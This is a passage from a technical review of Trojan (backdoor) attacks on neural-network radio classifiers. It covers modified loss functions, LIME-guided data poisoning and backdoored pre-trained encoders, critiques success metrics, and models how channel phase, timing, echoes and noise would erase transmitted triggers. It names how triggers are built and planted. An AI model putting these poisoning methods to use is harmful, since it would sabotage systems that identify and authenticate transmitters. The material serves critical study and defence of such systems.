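If the attacker leaves the labels unchanged, training can teach the network to ignore the trigger. For example, when a segment from radio 3 contains the trigger and keeps its correct label, ordinary training teaches the network to answer "radio 3" even with the trigger present. Huang, Liu and Wang avoided this in their modulation attack by altering only records of the target class.

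Tang and colleagues change the loss function instead. For each triggered segment, they replace the poison-label penalty with

$$\frac{1}{L\big(F(x\oplus\delta),\,y\big)}$$

where *y* is the true label. This fraction gets smaller as *L* gets larger, so training now favours wrong answers on triggered segments. No honest developer would train a classifier this way. Someone who merely contributes recordings to a dataset can't carry out the attack, even though it is called clean-label, because somebody has to replace the loss function.

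That requirement also removes most of the reason for leaving the labels unchanged. An insider who writes the loss function could put the target label there, as in the poison-label version, without changing the stored label file. In either case, an inspector who compared that file with a log of transmissions would find nothing wrong.

The fraction also omits the target label, so it pushes triggered signals away from the right answer without specifying a wrong one. A network could satisfy it by labelling radio 3 as radio 5 and radio 5 as radio 9. The published training procedure has no target label either. Yet Tang and colleagues report that 99.80% to 100% of triggered segments received the target label, averaged over three randomly chosen targets. Either an undescribed step steered the signals to that class or the count included other wrong labels, but the paper doesn't give enough detail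 to tell which.

The clean-label triggers were also much stronger, scoring 0.062 to 0.069, about thirty times the scores of the first two poison-label triggers. These scores average the change over the whole segment. A trigger occupied at most a tenth of the segment, so the change within those samples averaged at least 60% of the signal's power. Clean accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the clean network's.

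### Poisoning only the data

Tianya Zhao and colleagues assume an attacker with much less control, who alters 10% of the training records but can't see the victim's network or change the loss function. The altered records carry the label of the first device, which is the target class, and the victim trains on the whole set in the normal way.

To choose where to put the trigger, the attacker trains a simple stand-in network and applies LIME, an explanation method similar to SHAP. LIME sets random combinations of a record's eight windows to zero and fits a weighted sum to the stand-in's outputs. The weights estimate how much each window contributes to recognising the target device, and the attacker puts the trigger in the window with the largest weight. This works on the victim's network only if both networks use roughly the same part of the record to identify the device. Zhao and colleagues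 argue that they should, because the fingerprint comes from the device and not from the network.

The attacker compresses the target device's records with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress a record and then reconstruct it, and uses the average of the compressed versions as the trigger. This is meant to plant something resembling the target's own fingerprint in the part of the record that matters most.

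Zhao and colleagues tested this on three public Wi-Fi datasets and four types of classifier. A fully connected network, a convolutional network and a recurrent network read I/Q samples directly, while a second convolutional network read spectrograms, which show how a signal's frequencies change over time. For comparison, they tried Gaussian noise as a trigger. The table's figures are percentages, and its third and fourth columns show clean accuracy before and after the explanation-guided attack.

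| Dataset and devices | Network | Clean accuracy, no Trojan | Clean accuracy, with Trojan | Success, explanation-guided trigger | Success, noise trigger |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ORACLE, 16 | Fully connected | 71.8 | 65.2 | 99.5 | 96.2 |
| | Convolutional | 93.9 | 87.6 | 97.9 | 92.1 |
| | Recurrent | 84.3 | 80.9 | 97.1 | 15.7 |
| | Spectrogram | 87.9 | 87.3 | 93.8 | 90.6 |
| WiSig, 130 | Fully connected | 93.4 | 94.2 | 99.4 | 95.7 |
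| | Convolutional | 96.7 | 94.7 | 97.8 | 93.1 |
| | Recurrent | 91.4 | 91.8 | 97.8 | 74.7 |
| | Spectrogram | 97.3 | 97.9 | 99.2 | 99.3 |
| CORES, 58 | Fully connected | 99.0 | 99.3 | 100.0 | 93.3 |
| | Convolutional | 99.5 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 97.0 |
| | Recurrent | 98.9 | 98.7 | 99.9 | 28.9 |
| | Spectrogram | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 91.1 |

The recurrent network was unusually resistant to the noise trigger, which succeeded only about 16% of the time on ORACLE and 29% on CORES, although it did much better on WiSig. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a recurrent network resists noise because it learns patterns over long stretches of the signal. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same type of network learned a noisy trigger well when the disturbance stayed in one place. In another of their tests, noise confined to the window that LIME had chosen succeeded 97.8% of the time on ORACLE.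 A crude trigger that heavily altered the first eight samples reached 96.9% without LIME.

In these comparisons, the autoencoder added little to the success rate. On ORACLE's recurrent network, noise in the chosen window did slightly better than the autoencoder's values, which scored 97.1%. However, the autoencoder's trigger changed the record less and usually reduced clean accuracy less.

The drop in clean accuracy was largest on ORACLE, whose radios are all the same model. There, all four triggers reduced the accuracy of the three networks that read I/Q samples, and the explanation-guided trigger reduced it by 3.4 to 6.6 percentage points. On CORES, where the clean networks recognised nearly every device, accuracy hardly changed. This fits the idea that poisoning does the most damage where the fingerprints are hardest to tell apart, though the datasets differ in many other ways. Tang and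 colleagues' attack lowered accuracy on the ORACLE radios by only about half a point. Their attacker could adjust the loss function to protect clean accuracy, but they also had about twenty times as many segments, so control of the training may not explain the whole difference.

Zhao and colleagues collected a fourth dataset from ten transmitters using LoRa, a long-range, low-power protocol for small devices. Without a Trojan, the convolutional network identified 80.5% of these signals correctly, the recurrent one 72.5% and the spectrogram one 81.6%. The fully connected network identified only about 20%, so the researchers left it out. All four triggers worked on the two networks that read I/Q samples, and this time the recurrent network didn't resist the noise. All four worked less well on spectrograms, and every attack reduced clean accuracy.

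Zhao and colleagues don't report how a clean network labelled the triggered signals, which would have been an important control. They built the trigger from the target's own features and placed it where a network detects them, expecting the victim's network to recognise those features and "naturally" answer with the target's label. A clean network might do the same, in which case the attack would partly be imitation, which needs no Trojan. The plain noise triggers suggest that poisoning accounts for most of the attack's success, since noise contains nothing of the target's fingerprint and still succeeded in most cases. A longer version of the study, *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Attacks Against Model-Agnostic RF Fingerprinting Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), also considers the attack under domain shift.

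### A Trojan in someone else's encoder

An attacker may not need the victim's training data. In *Protocol-agnostic and Data-free Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models in RF Fingerprinting*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) plant the Trojan in a pre-trained encoder. The attacker retrains a clean encoder on a fairly small set of unlabelled signals and publishes it as an improved version. The attacker never sees the recordings, labels or finished classifier of a developer who downloads it.

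If *E*(*x*) is the list of features that the clean encoder produces for a signal *x*, and *E_b*(*x*) the list from the altered one, retraining tries to reduce

$$\sum_{\text{clean}}\big\|E_b(x)-E(x)\big\|^2\;+\;\sum_{\text{triggered}}\big\|E_b(x\oplus t_j)-v_j\big\|^2$$

The first term makes the altered encoder process ordinary signals as the clean one did. The second makes it produce a fixed output *v_j* whenever trigger *t_j* is present, regardless of which device sent the signal. The attacker can't know which label these signals will get, because that depends on the decision boundaries of the developer's classifier. Zhao and colleagues therefore used eight triggers, each with its own output, hoping the outputs would fall into different classes.

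Zhao and colleagues planted triggers in nine encoders, five that read I/Q samples and four that read spectrograms. The triggers were short bursts of noise about 22 dB below the signal. Some encoders had learned by filling in hidden parts of a signal, and others by matching altered copies of the same signal. The researchers then built classifiers on the encoders for ORACLE, WiSig, CORES and two sets of ten LoRa devices, one of them the public dataset NetSTAR.

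In this study, the researchers also tested the triggers on classifiers built on clean encoders, where accuracy fell by between 0.02 and 5.75 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Classifiers built on the altered encoders mislabeled most triggered signals, so the Trojan was clearly responsible. The Trojan usually had little effect on accuracy for ordinary signals. The largest drop was on ORACLE, from 61.3% to 55.7%. The Trojan usually still worked after parts of the encoder were retrained on clean data, as a cautious developer might do.

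### Why 90% error may be no better than guessing

Because the attacker can't choose the target class, Zhao and colleagues count a triggered signal as a success if it receives any wrong label. This untargeted success rate can look impressive when it means very little. A classifier that guesses at random among *K* equally common devices is wrong in

$$\frac{K-1}{K}$$

of cases. With ten devices, that is 90%. A coin-tossing machine that had never received a radio signal would achieve the same "attack success".

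A Trojan that forces the same label onto every triggered signal can also have an untargeted rate of 90%. If every triggered signal is labeled "device 4" and one in ten came from device 4, the other nine labels are wrong. The untargeted rate therefore can't be used to tell whether a classifier is making random errors or giving the same answer every time. Zhao and colleagues point out that 90% is equivalent to a random guess and take it to mean that the system has broken down completely. That is fair from the user's point of view, but an attacker who can make every emitter look like device 4 has some control over what an analyst sees, whereas one who causes random errors only disrupts the classifier.

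Their second measure, the targeted ratio, reflects this difference more closely. It is the number of distinct classes that the triggers reached, divided by eight, and it ranged from 25% (two classes) to 100% (all eight). The table compares both measures with chance. Its last column gives the expected number of distinct classes, *K*(1 − (1 − 1/*K*)⁸), if each trigger lands on a device independently and at random.

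| Dataset | Devices | Error from guessing | Untargeted success across nine encoders | Distinct classes reached: mean (range) | Distinct classes expected by chance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ORACLE | 16 | 93.8% | 90.8–93.8% | 5.1 (2–8) | 6.5 |
| WiSig | 130 | 99.2% | 89.7–98.8% | 7.0 (5–8) | 7.8 |
| CORES | 58 | 98.3% | 87.3–97.3% | 5.0 (3–8) | 7.5 |
| NetSTAR (LoRa) | 10 | 90.0% | 72.8–89.5% | 5.0 (3–7) | 5.7 |
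| Own LoRa set | 10 | 90.0% | 89.4–90.8% | 3.9 (3–5) | 5.7 |

No result beats guessing by as much as one percentage point, and many do worse than guessing. A result below guessing means that some triggered signals kept their correct labels more often than they would by chance. In the lowest NetSTAR result, 27% of triggered signals still received the right label, compared with about 80% of ordinary signals for the same classifier. If each trigger either worked fully or not at all, it must have failed about a quarter of the time.

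The untargeted rate also includes errors the classifier would have made anyway. On the researchers' own LoRa devices, one Trojaned classifier had a clean accuracy of 57.6%, so it mislabelled more than four in ten signals that had no trigger.

The triggers reached about five distinct classes on average, and in every dataset they reached fewer than random placement would produce. Several of the fixed outputs evidently fell within the same device's region. Zhao and colleagues don't state what share of a trigger's signals must receive a label for that class to count as reached, so the ratio doesn't show how consistent each trigger was. A table of the labels given to each trigger's signals would show whether most received one device's label, which points to a working Trojan, or were spread evenly across devices, which points to confusion.

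An attacker who wants a particular emitter to pass for another would also have to learn which trigger produces which label. That requires some access to the victim classifier's outputs, which the attack doesn't provide.

### Five devices in an office

*Unveiling the Threat* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the encoder study, adds a hardware experiment. Zhao and colleagues recorded LoRa signals from five devices at three positions in a 4.4 by 5.1 metre office. They tested the Trojan in two encoders, one that takes I/Q samples and one that takes spectrograms. They report high untargeted success and targeted ratios at all three positions. Random guessing among five devices would already give 80% error.

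At the position closest to the receiver, clean accuracy was higher and the Trojan succeeded less often. The paper suggests that cleaner channels may weaken the trigger. A simpler possibility is that a fixed-size trigger is smaller relative to a stronger signal, although scaling every record to the same power would prevent this.

The experiment changed the path that the devices' signals took to the receiver, but there is no evidence that it changed the trigger's path. Zhao and colleagues consistently describe the trigger as injected into the input I/Q data, and they don't mention any device transmitting it. The results therefore suggest that the Trojan can work on fingerprints recorded at different positions in one room, but they don't show that its trigger would still work after being transmitted over the air.

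### Satellites and radar

Beyond Wi-Fi and LoRa, *Backdoor Attacks Against Low-Earth Orbit Satellite Fingerprinting*, by Zhao, Wang and colleagues, applied Trojans to classifiers that identify satellite transmitters. Zhao and colleagues later described this work as an extension to few-shot learning, in which a model learns to recognise a new device from a handful of examples. *SATversary* (2025) examines a wider set of attacks, including jamming, spoofing and dataset poisoning, on SatIQ, which authenticates transmitters in the Iridium satellite network. It includes tests in the real world and through a channel emulator. Poisoning a dataset doesn't necessarily plant a Trojan, so these tests aren't directly comparable with the attacks above.

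There seems to be little or no published work on Trojan attacks against radar emitter or waveform recognisers. Salmi and Bogucka's 2026 review of Trojan attacks on radio classifiers lists only attacks on modulation classification, RF fingerprinting or both. Radar recognisers could still be vulnerable, because they can use the same kinds of network and a supplier or contractor could tamper with their training in the same ways.

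The success rates for Wi-Fi and LoRa can't be assumed to hold for radar, however. Zhao and colleagues note that fingerprint classifiers for communications devices typically train only on the preamble, the fixed sequence at the start of a packet. The input is therefore nearly the same waveform every time, and an attacker can place the trigger at a known position in it. A radar may change its pulse shape, frequency or timing from one moment to the next. Many systems that identify radar types also work from measurements of each pulse, such as its frequency, width and arrival time, rather than from raw I/Q samples. A trigger that altered a few samples inside a pulse might not change any of those measurements.

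## Working out what the radio channel does to a trigger

Most of the triggers described so far reached the classifier unaltered because the experimenters inserted them into recorded samples. The radio channel alters a transmitted trigger, and a fairly simple model of reception is enough to estimate how much of each published trigger would remain.

### A model of reception

Suppose a transmitter sends the samples *s*. The receiver records

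$$r[n] = e^{j(\varphi + 2\pi \Delta f\, n/f_s)}\sum_{l} h[l]\,s[n-l-d] + w[n]$$

Here *n* counts samples, *f_s* is the sampling rate and *w* is noise. Each *h*[*l*] is the strength and phase of the copy that arrives *l* samples after the earliest one, and the sum, a convolution, adds up all the copies. The signal starts *d* samples into the record. The angle φ is the phase difference between the two oscillators at the start of the record, and Δ*f* is the carrier frequency offset. Many receivers then rescale the record to a fixed energy, and some apply an equaliser, a filter meant to undo *h*.

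A transmitted trigger *t* changes the signal *s* to *s* + *t*, so the same *h*, φ, Δ*f* and *d* apply to both *s* and *t*. A superposed trigger needs separate values for these four parameters.

A useful measure of the damage is the match between the pattern the network learned, *t*, and the pattern that arrives, *t′*:

$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{Re}\sum_n t^*[n]\,t'[n]}{\sqrt{\sum_n |t[n]|^2\,\sum_n |t'[n]|^2}}$$

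A value of 1 means the same shape, 0 means no resemblance, and −1 means the same shape upside down. A neural network doesn't compute ρ and may tolerate changes that lower it, so ρ can't be converted into an attack success rate.

### Why a rotation looks like another carrier phase

The phase-rotation trigger multiplies every sample by the same number, *e*^(−jθ). Convolution is linear, so this number can move outside it:

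$$h * \left(e^{-j\theta}s\right) = e^{-j\theta}\,(h * s)$$

No combination of gain, delay and echoes can remove the rotation. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu write the received signal as *y* = *Hx′* + *n*, where *x′* is the rotated signal, and correctly note that the attacker does not need to know the channel *H*. However, this does not guarantee that the receiver can recognise the trigger.

A signal rotated by θ and received with oscillator phase φ is identical to an ordinary signal received with phase φ − θ. If φ is equally likely to take any value, so is φ − θ, and rotation doesn't change the statistics of thermal noise. Triggered and ordinary recordings then have the same statistics, so no classifier can separate them. The Trojan wouldn't form during training either, because the poisoned 16-QAM records would be indistinguishable from ordinary 16-QAM records with some wrong labels.

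A constant rotation can therefore carry information only if the training data have a preferred phase. Even then, some angles can't be detected. Random data fill the four quadrants of a 16-QAM plot equally, so a 90-degree rotation leaves the signal's statistics unchanged, and a 100-degree rotation looks the same as a 10-degree one.

Signals at a real receiver rarely have a preferred phase unless the receiver corrects the phase. A frequency offset of only 1 kHz rotates the phase through a full cycle every millisecond, so two records that start at unpredictable times will have unrelated phases, even if the oscillators were once in phase.

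### The phases in RadioML 2016.10A

The 2019 attack worked on RadioML 2016.10A, so the phases in that dataset cannot be evenly spread. If they were, the classifier would label rotated and ordinary 16-QAM as 8PSK equally often, and with only two classes, the attack success rate and the accuracy on ordinary 16-QAM would add up to 100%. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu report attack success above 90%, with accuracy on ordinary signals close to that of a clean network. At noise levels where a clean network does well, the two figures add up to far more than 100%.

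A second result supports the same conclusion. When Davaslioglu and Sagduyu trained on randomly rotated records, accuracy on ordinary signals at 10 dB fell from 80% to 52%, and to 37% when they also rotated the test signals. If the phases in the original data were already random, rotation would not change the data's statistics, and accuracy should have stayed at 80%.

The dataset's documentation is less conclusive. O'Shea and West list random carrier phase among the effects found in virtually every real radio system, but they don't describe giving each record its own random phase. The documentation for GNU Radio's *Dynamic Channel Model*, the simulation block they used, lists settings for frequency drift, fading and noise but none for starting phase. *Data Augmentation for Deep Learning-based Radio Modulation Classification* (2019) also omits random phase from its list of the dataset's impairments.

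Yashashwi, Sethi and Chaporkar (2018), in *A Learnable Distortion Correction Module for Modulation Recognition*, report that the simulation samples at 200 kHz and that the carrier frequency takes a random step with a standard deviation of 0.01 Hz at each sample. Starting from no offset, this drift typically turns the phase by about 0.015 degrees during a 128-sample record and takes roughly 31,000 samples to turn it by one radian (57 degrees). Short simulation runs would therefore keep a preferred phase, but a single run long enough to supply 1,000 records could lose it. The settings alone don't show whether the preferred phase was kept or lost.

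The simulated fading also blurs the phase. Its direct path has four times the power of the scattered signal, so for a single path the phase spreads by about 20 degrees around that of the direct path. If the direct path has the same phase in every record, a rotation much smaller than this spread would be hard to see in any single record.

Yashashwi and colleagues also trained a small network to estimate and undo the phase and frequency errors in each record. Its phase corrections fell between 150 and 270 degrees, most often at 240, which suggests a preferred phase but doesn't prove one. The network learned only from modulation labels, so it could have learned any rotation that helped the classifier. A 90-degree range is also enough to align QPSK or 16-QAM signals, whatever their original phases.

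Anyone with the dataset could check more directly whether the carrier phases were random. Raising the samples of a QPSK record to the fourth power removes the data and leaves four times the carrier phase. If the phases were random, a histogram of the resulting phases from many strong records would be flat.

Other datasets treat phase differently. *SigNet* (2020) describes the Sig2019-12 dataset, where each signal's phase offset is random over the full circle, so a constant rotation would carry no information. RML22, a more realistic successor to the 2016 data, includes a phase offset among its impairments, according to *Distributed Multi-Task Learning for Joint Wireless Signal Enhancement and Recognition* (2025).

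Modulation classifiers can work well without a preferred phase. *RF Signal Classification with Synthetic Training Data and its Real-World Performance* (2022) reports up to 95% accuracy on strong real signals after training on simulated ones. Adding random phases to the training data made very little difference.

Davaslioglu and Sagduyu's claim that their attack works "over different channel conditions" is therefore much narrower than it sounds. They varied the noise level, but their data kept the preferred phase that the trigger depends on. Salmi and Bogucka still relied on this claim in their 2026 clipping study to justify testing triggers without fading.

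### A second transmitter has its own channel

Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Classifiers of Wireless Signals*, use a model that also suits a superposed trigger. In the notation used here, it is

$$r = h_v * s + h_a * t_\tau + w$$

The victim's signal travels through *h_v* and the attacker's through *h_a*, and τ is the time lag between the two signals. Each channel includes its transmitter's phase.

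This equation reduces to the one in Salmi and Bogucka's test only if *h_a* is 1 and τ is 0. The second transmitter would need perfect timing, the right phase and strength, and a path without echoes. Their training signals each have a phase offset and pass through a stage that cancels clipping noise, the distortion that forms the trigger. The test triggers have no phase offset and don't pass through that stage.

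**Phase.** If the trigger's phase differs from the learned one by φ, the match is cos φ. An error of 60 degrees halves the match, 90 degrees reduces it to zero, and a larger error inverts the pattern. When the two transmitters are not synchronised, every phase is equally likely, so the match averages zero and is at least one half in only a third of transmissions.

The trigger's strength relative to the victim's signal depends on how far each transmitter is from the receiver. In open space, doubling the attacker's distance weakens the trigger by 6 dB and doesn't change the victim's signal. Rescaling the record can't restore the original ratio, because it multiplies the trigger and the signal by the same number.

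**Timing.** Many published triggers are noise-like, with values that change independently from sample to sample. If a 40-sample trigger of this kind slips by one sample, each value lines up with an unrelated neighbour, and the size of the correlation typically falls to about 1/√40, or 0.16. A half-sample slip reduces the correlation to about 0.64 for noise that fills the sampled bandwidth. At a million samples per second (1 MS/s), one sample lasts a microsecond, during which a radio wave travels 300 metres.

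A slip does the most harm to a trigger that the network learned at fixed positions in the record. It does much less harm to a trigger that works at random positions, such as Huang, Liu and Wang's patch. It would also harm a smooth pattern less than a noise-like one.

A disturbance that is the same for every signal can still work after it shifts by whole windows, the blocks of samples that the classifier labels. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler argue that it does not tolerate shifts by part of a window in the same way.

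### Echoes, filters and equalisers

Echoes do the most damage to patterns that change quickly. In the RadioML simulation, the two later paths have 0.8 and 0.3 times the amplitude of the first and arrive 0.9 and 1.7 samples after it. These delays are short compared with a symbol of eight samples, so the echoes change the signal's shape fairly little. A noise-like trigger changes more, because the echoes add nearly unrelated values to it. Ignoring fading, its match with the original would be about

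$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1^2 + 0.8^2 + 0.3^2}} = 0.76$$

That alone probably wouldn't erase a trigger. Indoors, the paths usually differ in length by metres or tens of metres, a delay of a small fraction of a sample at 1 MS/s, so the echoes act mainly as a single change in strength and phase. Moving either antenna by part of a wavelength can alter that phase, which still matters for a superposed trigger.

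A receiver's filters can remove more of the trigger than the echoes do. In *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* (2019), Flowers, Buehrer and Headley point out that radio front ends reject energy outside the wanted band and could filter out fast-changing disturbances. Their test signals have eight samples per symbol and occupy about a sixth of the sampled bandwidth. A noise-like trigger written into the samples spreads across the whole sampled bandwidth, so a filter that passed only the signal's band would remove about five-sixths of the trigger's energy, a reduction of nearly 8 dB.

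An equaliser affects the three delivery methods differently. It normally estimates the channel from symbols whose values are known in advance. If an emitter rotates its whole transmission, those symbols rotate too, so the channel estimate includes the rotation and the equaliser removes it. If the emitter instead adds a patch outside those symbols, the equaliser tends to restore the patch along with the signal.

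The equaliser divides the received signal at each frequency by the victim's channel, *H_v*. A superposed trigger arrives through a different channel, *H_a*, so equalisation leaves it multiplied by *H_a*/*H_v*. This makes the trigger stronger at frequencies where the victim's signal is weak. A digital trigger added after equalisation is unaffected.

### Frequency offset and noise

Over *N* samples, a frequency offset turns the phase by

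$$360^\circ \times \frac{\Delta f\,N}{f_s}$$

A frequency offset of 1 kHz rotates the trigger's phase by 46 degrees over 128 samples at 1 MS/s. This barely changes the pattern's shape, and the match stays above 0.85 if the phase is otherwise right. But at 7.8 kHz the phase makes one full turn within the record, and if the trigger has constant strength and fills the record, its samples' contributions to the match cancel.

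Offsets before correction can be much larger. Yashashwi and colleagues give the example of a 20 parts per million mismatch at 4 GHz, or 80 kHz, which would rotate the phase about ten full turns in the same record. A receiver normally estimates and removes most of the offset, so only the residual error matters. With a superposed trigger, however, a receiver that locks onto the victim's carrier does not remove the frequency difference between the victim's oscillator and the attacker's.

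Some recent benchmarks still use mild frequency offsets. *DKDNet* (2026) simulates an offset of 50 Hz at 200 kHz sampling, which rotates the phase by only 11.5 degrees over 128 samples. In Sig2019-12, the offset can reach a tenth of the sampling rate, which rotates the phase by 36 degrees per sample. An attack that worked with the smaller offset might fail with the larger one.

Noise limits even a trigger that arrives with the right shape, phase and timing. The best possible detector adds up the trigger's energy over all its samples and compares the total with the noise power in one sample. For a trigger *D* decibels below the signal in total energy, the detection margin is

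$$M = \text{SNR} + 10\log_{10}N - D$$

The noise bursts in Zhao and colleagues' encoder attack were about 22 dB below the signal. For a trigger of that size in a 256-sample record, the margin is 10 + 24 − 22 = 12 dB on a 10 dB link. A detector given the exact trigger and the signal beneath it would be wrong about 0.2% of the time. On a 0 dB link, the margin falls to 2 dB and the error rate rises to about 18%. A phase error of 60 degrees would reduce the margin by 6 dB on either link.

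These are limits on how well any classifier can tell triggered signals from ordinary ones. On the weak link, a network could still give most triggered signals the target label, but only by giving that label to many ordinary signals too.

### Which effects would erase which triggers

The table applies these results to the published triggers. Its entries are deductions from the model, except where they mention a test. For triggers that experimenters wrote into stored samples, the entries describe what would happen if an attacker tried to send those triggers by radio.

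| Trigger | Most likely to erase or weaken it | Should withstand |
|---|---|---|
| Phase rotation (Davaslioglu and Sagduyu) | Random carrier phase erases it completely; so does phase correction | Echoes, gain and rescaling |
| Hidden 40-sample patch (Huang, Liu and Wang) | The second transmitter's phase and strength; filtering | Small delays, since tests used random positions |
| Amplifier clipping (Salmi and Bogucka) | The second transmitter's phase and echoes; cancellation of clipping noise | Rescaling |
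| Explanation-guided patch (Salmi and Bogucka) | Noise, because the patch is very weak | Echoes and random phase, both included in the simulated test |
| Trigger trained with the network (Tang and colleagues) | An unpredictable start to the segment; filtering | Rescaling |
| Patch built from the target's records (Zhao and colleagues) | The second transmitter's phase and timing, if superposed | Uncertain arrival time, if the emitter sends it and the receiver finds the start of the packet |
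| Noise bursts for a pre-trained encoder (Zhao and colleagues) | Noise on weak links; phase and timing, if superposed | Rescaling, which changes the amplitude by only about 0.3% |
| Triggers made for each signal (Zhang, Li and colleagues; Xu, Fang and colleagues) | Any mismatch with the victim's waveform, if superposed | Shared gain and delay, if the emitter sends them |

Only the rotation fails for a reason that training cannot overcome. The other triggers differ in shape from the signal, so traces of them may remain after distortion. A network may also learn to recognise a distorted trigger if the poisoned training signals contained similar distortions.

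### Evidence from related attacks

The earliest evidence of how a radio channel affects such disturbances comes from research on adversarial examples. Flowers and colleagues tested both digital and transmitted disturbances. They call the transmitted ones "over the air", but they simulated the channel in GNU Radio and used no radio hardware.

Small errors in reception restored some of the classifier's accuracy. A frequency offset of 0.1% of the sampling rate, the smallest tested, raised accuracy on the disturbed signals by about 10%. That offset turns the phase by 46 degrees over 128 samples, as in the 1 kHz example above. The classifier had trained on offsets ten times as large, so its accuracy on ordinary signals was unaffected. Moving the window by four samples, half a symbol, raised accuracy by up to 20% when the disturbance was 12 dB below the signal.

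The effect of noise depended on the modulation. In one BPSK example, the classifier recovered the right label on average once the noise had about half the power of the disturbance. Flowers and colleagues did not see this recovery in their individual 8PSK and 16-QAM examples.

When the emitter added a disturbance 8 dB below its own BPSK signal, it also needed about 2 dB more power to keep the same bit error rate. A transmitted trigger of similar strength could require a similar increase in power, which gives an emitter's owner a reason to keep the trigger weak.

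Later, Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler modelled the attacker as a second transmitter with its own channel and a time lag. They tested classifiers that identify modulation or radio protocol, and found that low-power disturbances could reduce accuracy significantly despite misalignment and channel effects, so it is unwise to assume that an unsynchronised attacker is harmless. However, such an attack succeeds if it causes any wrong label, whereas a Trojan is meant to produce a particular one.

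Adversarial examples differ from Trojans in other ways too. An attacker often computes the disturbance for one particular signal, and a small change can push that signal back over the decision boundary. A Trojaned network is trained on its trigger, so it may respond to a wider range of versions of it. The 2019 losses show which effects an experimenter should include, but not how much a Trojan would lose.

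There is still very little direct evidence on Trojans in a shared radio channel. Salmi and Bogucka's clipping attack is the closest in concept, but it was only simulated. There seems to be no published 2026 experiment in which one radio sends the trigger while another sends the signal the attacker wants mislabelled.

In *Physical Backdoor Attacks against mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition*, Bi, Singha and colleagues planted a Trojan in a classifier that recognises six hand gestures from millimetre-wave radar reflections. The trigger was a small aluminium plate on the person making the gesture. They trained the classifier on recordings from a hallway and tested the attack in a classroom.

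With the plate in the intended position, the attack succeeded 84% of the time. Success fell to 66% with the plate in a poor position, such as on the leg, and to 48% when the choice of poisoned radar frames was also poor. A plate hidden under clothing still worked 82% of the time. In a separate test with their best model, Bi and colleagues found that the attack worked at every angle but sometimes failed when the distance changed. They suggest that changes in signal strength may explain the failures.

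These results show that a physical trigger can work in a room the classifier hasn't seen. But the experiment avoids the hardest problem for a superposed radio trigger, because the radar compares each reflection with the signal it sent, so there is no second oscillator with an unknown phase. The plate also moves with the person and doesn't need to be timed. Bi and colleagues don't report a digital version of the attack, so it is unclear how much making the trigger physical reduced its success.

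An audio experiment does allow that comparison. In *Inaudible Backdoor Attack via Stealthy Frequency Trigger Injection in Audio Spectrogram*, Zhang, Phan and colleagues (2024) attacked systems that recognise spoken keywords and speakers, using a trigger quieter than the background noise. They report a success rate above 98.2% in digital tests and a lower one, above 81.0%, in physical tests, even though they had designed the trigger to tolerate changes in speech and timing. Sound reaches a microphone without a radio carrier, so the physical tests didn't include the unknown carrier phase that a superposed radio trigger also has to overcome. The size of the drop therefore can't be applied to radio.

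## Allowing for other receivers, places and days

After training, the path through the air can change, and owners may also replace receivers, move antennas or leave a classifier running for months. Any of these can cause an emitter classifier to lose most of its accuracy, with or without a Trojan. An attacker may therefore be relying on a network that no longer recognises the transmitters, and an auditor may find wrong labels that no Trojan caused.

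### A fingerprint belongs to two radios

The receiver adds its own flaws to the signal, including a second mirror image from its mixer. If the earlier model of I/Q imbalance is applied first to the transmitter (T) and then to the receiver (R), leaving out the channel and the oscillators, the result is

$$r = (\mu_R\mu_T + \nu_R\nu_T^*)\,s + (\mu_R\nu_T + \nu_R\mu_T^*)\,s^*$$

The factors μ are close to 1 and the factors ν are small, so the mirror image in the recording has a strength of roughly ν_T + ν_R. The samples contain only this sum, so a network trained at one receiver can't separate the two radios' contributions. *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* gives a fuller model, in which the recorded frequency offset is the difference between the two radios' oscillators, and the transmitter's filter, the air path and the receiver's filter combine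 into a single response.

Suppose transmitter A runs 300 Hz above the receiver's frequency and transmitter B runs 800 Hz above it. If the owner installs a new receiver that runs 500 Hz lower, A appears 800 Hz above it, as B did before. A classifier that relied on the frequency offset would label A as B every time.

*Deep Learning based Cross-Receiver Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification Under Varying Channels* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also models the receiver's first amplifier, which in a cheap radio distorts strong signals more than weak ones. Its simulation had twelve Wi-Fi transmitters and three receivers. A network trained on raw I/Q samples from one receiver identified the transmitter for 95.17% of that receiver's signals, but for only 55.41% and 42.73% of the signals from the other two. Yet the other receivers' versions of a test signal differed from the first receiver's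 by only about 0.8% and 1.6% of the signal's energy.

These small differences matter because the fingerprint is even smaller. *Gauge-Invariant Bilinear Deep Unfolding for Cross-Domain Specific Emitter Identification* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the transmitter's own nonlinear distortions at 25 to 40 dB below the carrier, or at most about 0.3% of its energy.

He and colleagues largely restored the lost accuracy. They passed signals from one transmitter through both the old and the new receiver over a simulated cable, then trained a small network to convert the new receiver's samples into the old one's. With this correction, their best classifier regained at least 90% accuracy at 24 dB. Real receivers drift and warm up, so the correction may not last as long as in a simulation.

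### How much accuracy is lost

Al-Shawabka, Restuccia and colleagues (2020), in *Exposing the Fingerprint*, recorded 20 software radios with the same radio circuitry over ten days, all sending the same Wi-Fi frame to one receiver. A network identified the radios with close to 100% accuracy when it was trained and tested on recordings from the same day. When it was tested on a different day's recordings, accuracy fell to 5%, the same as guessing.

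Each radio had its own antenna in its own position, so the network could have learned the positions. Al-Shawabka and colleagues therefore connected all the radios to the same antenna, and accuracy still fell from 83.45% to 8.72% on the second day. With a cable instead of an antenna, it fell from 87.41% to 29.68%.

They conclude that the network had learned the channel. The cable result only partly supports this, because the network still lost 58 percentage points over a cable, which has no multipath that could change overnight. *The Day-After-Tomorrow* (2023) also reports poor performance over a cable and rejects the unpredictable radio channel as the explanation. Something else must change between sessions, probably in the radios. Al-Shawabka and colleagues mention temperature and supply voltage as possible causes.

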